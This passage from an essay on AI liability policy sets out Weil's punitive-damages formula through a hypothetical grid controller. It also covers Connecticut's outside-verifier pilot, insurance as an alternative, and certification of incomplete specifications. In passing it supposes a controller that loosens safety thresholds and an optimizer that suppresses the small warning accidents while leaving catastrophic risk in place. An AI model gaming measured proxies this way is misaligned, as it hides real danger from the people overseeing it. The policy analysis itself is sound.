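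Suppose a utility is fully liable for its grid controller, which has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $200 billion blackout. The utility has $5 billion in assets, so almost none of that harm is compensable, and $N$ is about $20 million a year. The controller also causes $10 million a year of smaller losses. Of these, $4 million come from power surges after it loosens safety thresholds, which is also how it might cause the blackout, so $E_P$ is 1 for surges. The other $6 million come from unrelated faults, for which $E_P$ is 0. The average, weighted by losses, is 0.4. A bakery that loses $500,000 of equipment in a surge would receive punitive damages of

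$$\$20\text{m} \times \frac{0.5}{10} \times \frac{1}{0.4} = \$2.5\text{m}.$$

Victims of the unrelated faults would receive only compensation for their losses. In an average year, the utility would pay $10 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, which together equal the full expected harm.

Suppose a cautious controller would halve the chance of the blackout and cost $6 million a year. Under ordinary liability, the utility would save only $250,000 a year, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under Weil's rule, it would save about $10 million in punitive damages and should buy the controller. It might do so even without an insurer's discount, since some American states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, which leaves the utility to pay them itself.

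The method requires many small accidents for each catastrophe. The $500,000 surges happen eight times a year, or 80,000 times for every blackout. If there were only ten for every blackout, the utility would have to owe $20 billion in punitive damages for each surge, four times what it owns. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly for catastrophes that come with few warnings.

A company might also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this is a possible case of Goodhart's law. His formula offers some protection. If the utility halved all its small accidents but left the blackout risk unchanged, $C_T$ would halve, the bakery would receive $5 million instead of $2.5 million, and the yearly total would stay at $20 million. But the utility could eliminate surges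 altogether and leave the blackout risk in place, as an optimizer with claims in its score would tend to do. It would then pay no punitive damages.

Trout doubts courts could apply the rule. He thinks it may violate the constitutional right to due process, and he expects estimates of the uninsurable risk to vary widely. If a jury believed an expert who put the blackout risk at 1 in 1,000, the bakery's $2.5 million would become $25 million. Companies facing such uncertain awards might prefer to spend money on lawyers. Weil hopes technical evaluators can narrow the range by testing whether a system could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. They could use only what the company could have known when it deployed the system.

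Weil writes mainly about AI developers, but his rule could also apply to a utility, since his main example includes a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The rule would add little for most warehouses, where $N$ is close to zero.

### Connecticut's pilot for outside verifiers

An independent verification organization checks AI systems against a safety standard under a government licence. The nonprofit Fathom promotes this model as a division of labour in which the state sets safety goals and the verifiers work out how to test for them.

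The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. The verifiers will also have considerable influence over the goals, because each applicant must propose which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Companies choose whether to take part. The relevant section doesn't limit the pilot to frontier developers or define "artificial intelligence model", so a supplier of routing software could probably take part.

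A certified company can show its certificate to the court when someone sues over an injury or property damage. The certificate counts only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved, and the company can't use it against the state's attorney general. The company also can't use the certificate if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The certificate doesn't give the company immunity or create a presumption in its favour.

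Certification may not add much to existing law. Weil and Arnold note that a company accused of negligence can already argue that following good practice shows reasonable care. Suppose the trucking company expects a $7 million lawsuit over its router once in 50 years, and a certificate would lower its chance of losing from 60% to 40%. The certificate would save an average of $28,000 a year, but $20,000 of that would go to the insurer, which would have paid most of the award. The company's $8,000 share would not cover a $50,000 audit. A supplier could certify the router once for 100 carriers at $500 each, although verifiers must reassess a system after a material change in its use.

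Companies would have a better reason to get their AI systems certified if insurers charged less to insure certified systems. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to offer such discounts. It thinks this would create more demand for verification than any audit requirement now before a legislature.

Other bills offer more legal protection. An Ohio bill, still in committee in early August, would presume that a certified company is not liable for harm within the certified category, and a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct to overcome that presumption. A California bill that failed this year would have shielded certified developers from liability. Weil objects that a company with such a shield does only what earns it and stops looking for other affordable ways to reduce risk. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July,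 would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed verifiers, but it would not affect a company that only runs trucks.

### Who should choose the verifier

In most of these proposals, the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the verifier. Weil compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated. A verifier that fails too many routers may lose its customers to a more lenient one.

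CSIS, whose paper Fathom funded, replies that the state supervises verifiers and can withdraw their licences. It also says the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The section Connecticut enacted contains no such ban and only requires applicants to describe their conflict-of-interest policies. Even a complete ban on shares would leave verifiers dependent on repeat business. A state that can't judge AI systems itself would also struggle to tell which verifiers are too lenient.

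Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same experts, but it would have to pay if they were wrong. For catastrophes too large for the insurer to cover, Weil would require it to disclose its risk assessment and would hold it liable if the assessment were false.

An insurer risking its own money has a better reason to be accurate than a verifier paid by the company, but some cyber insurers still avoided thorough testing because customers preferred a shorter form. Weil relies on competition to keep premiums accurate, while Trout expects a single specialized insurer to do more for safety. The experience with cyber insurance supports Trout, although a single insurer could overcharge customers who have no alternative. CSIS wants to combine insurance with certification by having insurers use certificates while still risking their own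 capital. That combination is the most practical option for the trucking company, which needs insurance anyway, provided that its insurer helps choose the verifier.

### Certifying the wrong specification

Neither an honest verifier nor a well-paid insurer can test for a hazard that nobody has listed. Suppose a verifier checks speeds, driving hours and hard braking, then certifies that the trucking company's router keeps injuries to other road users below an acceptable level. The router later sends the truck down the school street, where it injures the cyclist. Her injury falls within the certified category, so a Connecticut court could admit the certificate as evidence even though no test had considered schools. If the state had approved only the category "crashes caused by tired drivers", the company could not use the certificate against her. Narrow categories therefore protect victims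 better but make a certificate less valuable to the company.

Connecticut's commissioner can withdraw a verifier's approval if a certified system causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the accident reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This correction will come slowly for serious crashes. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins, and the certified systems may not have had a major accident by then.

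The application rules require a verifier to name each risk and give a measurable target for it, so they also favour verified systems over quantilizers, much as insurers do.
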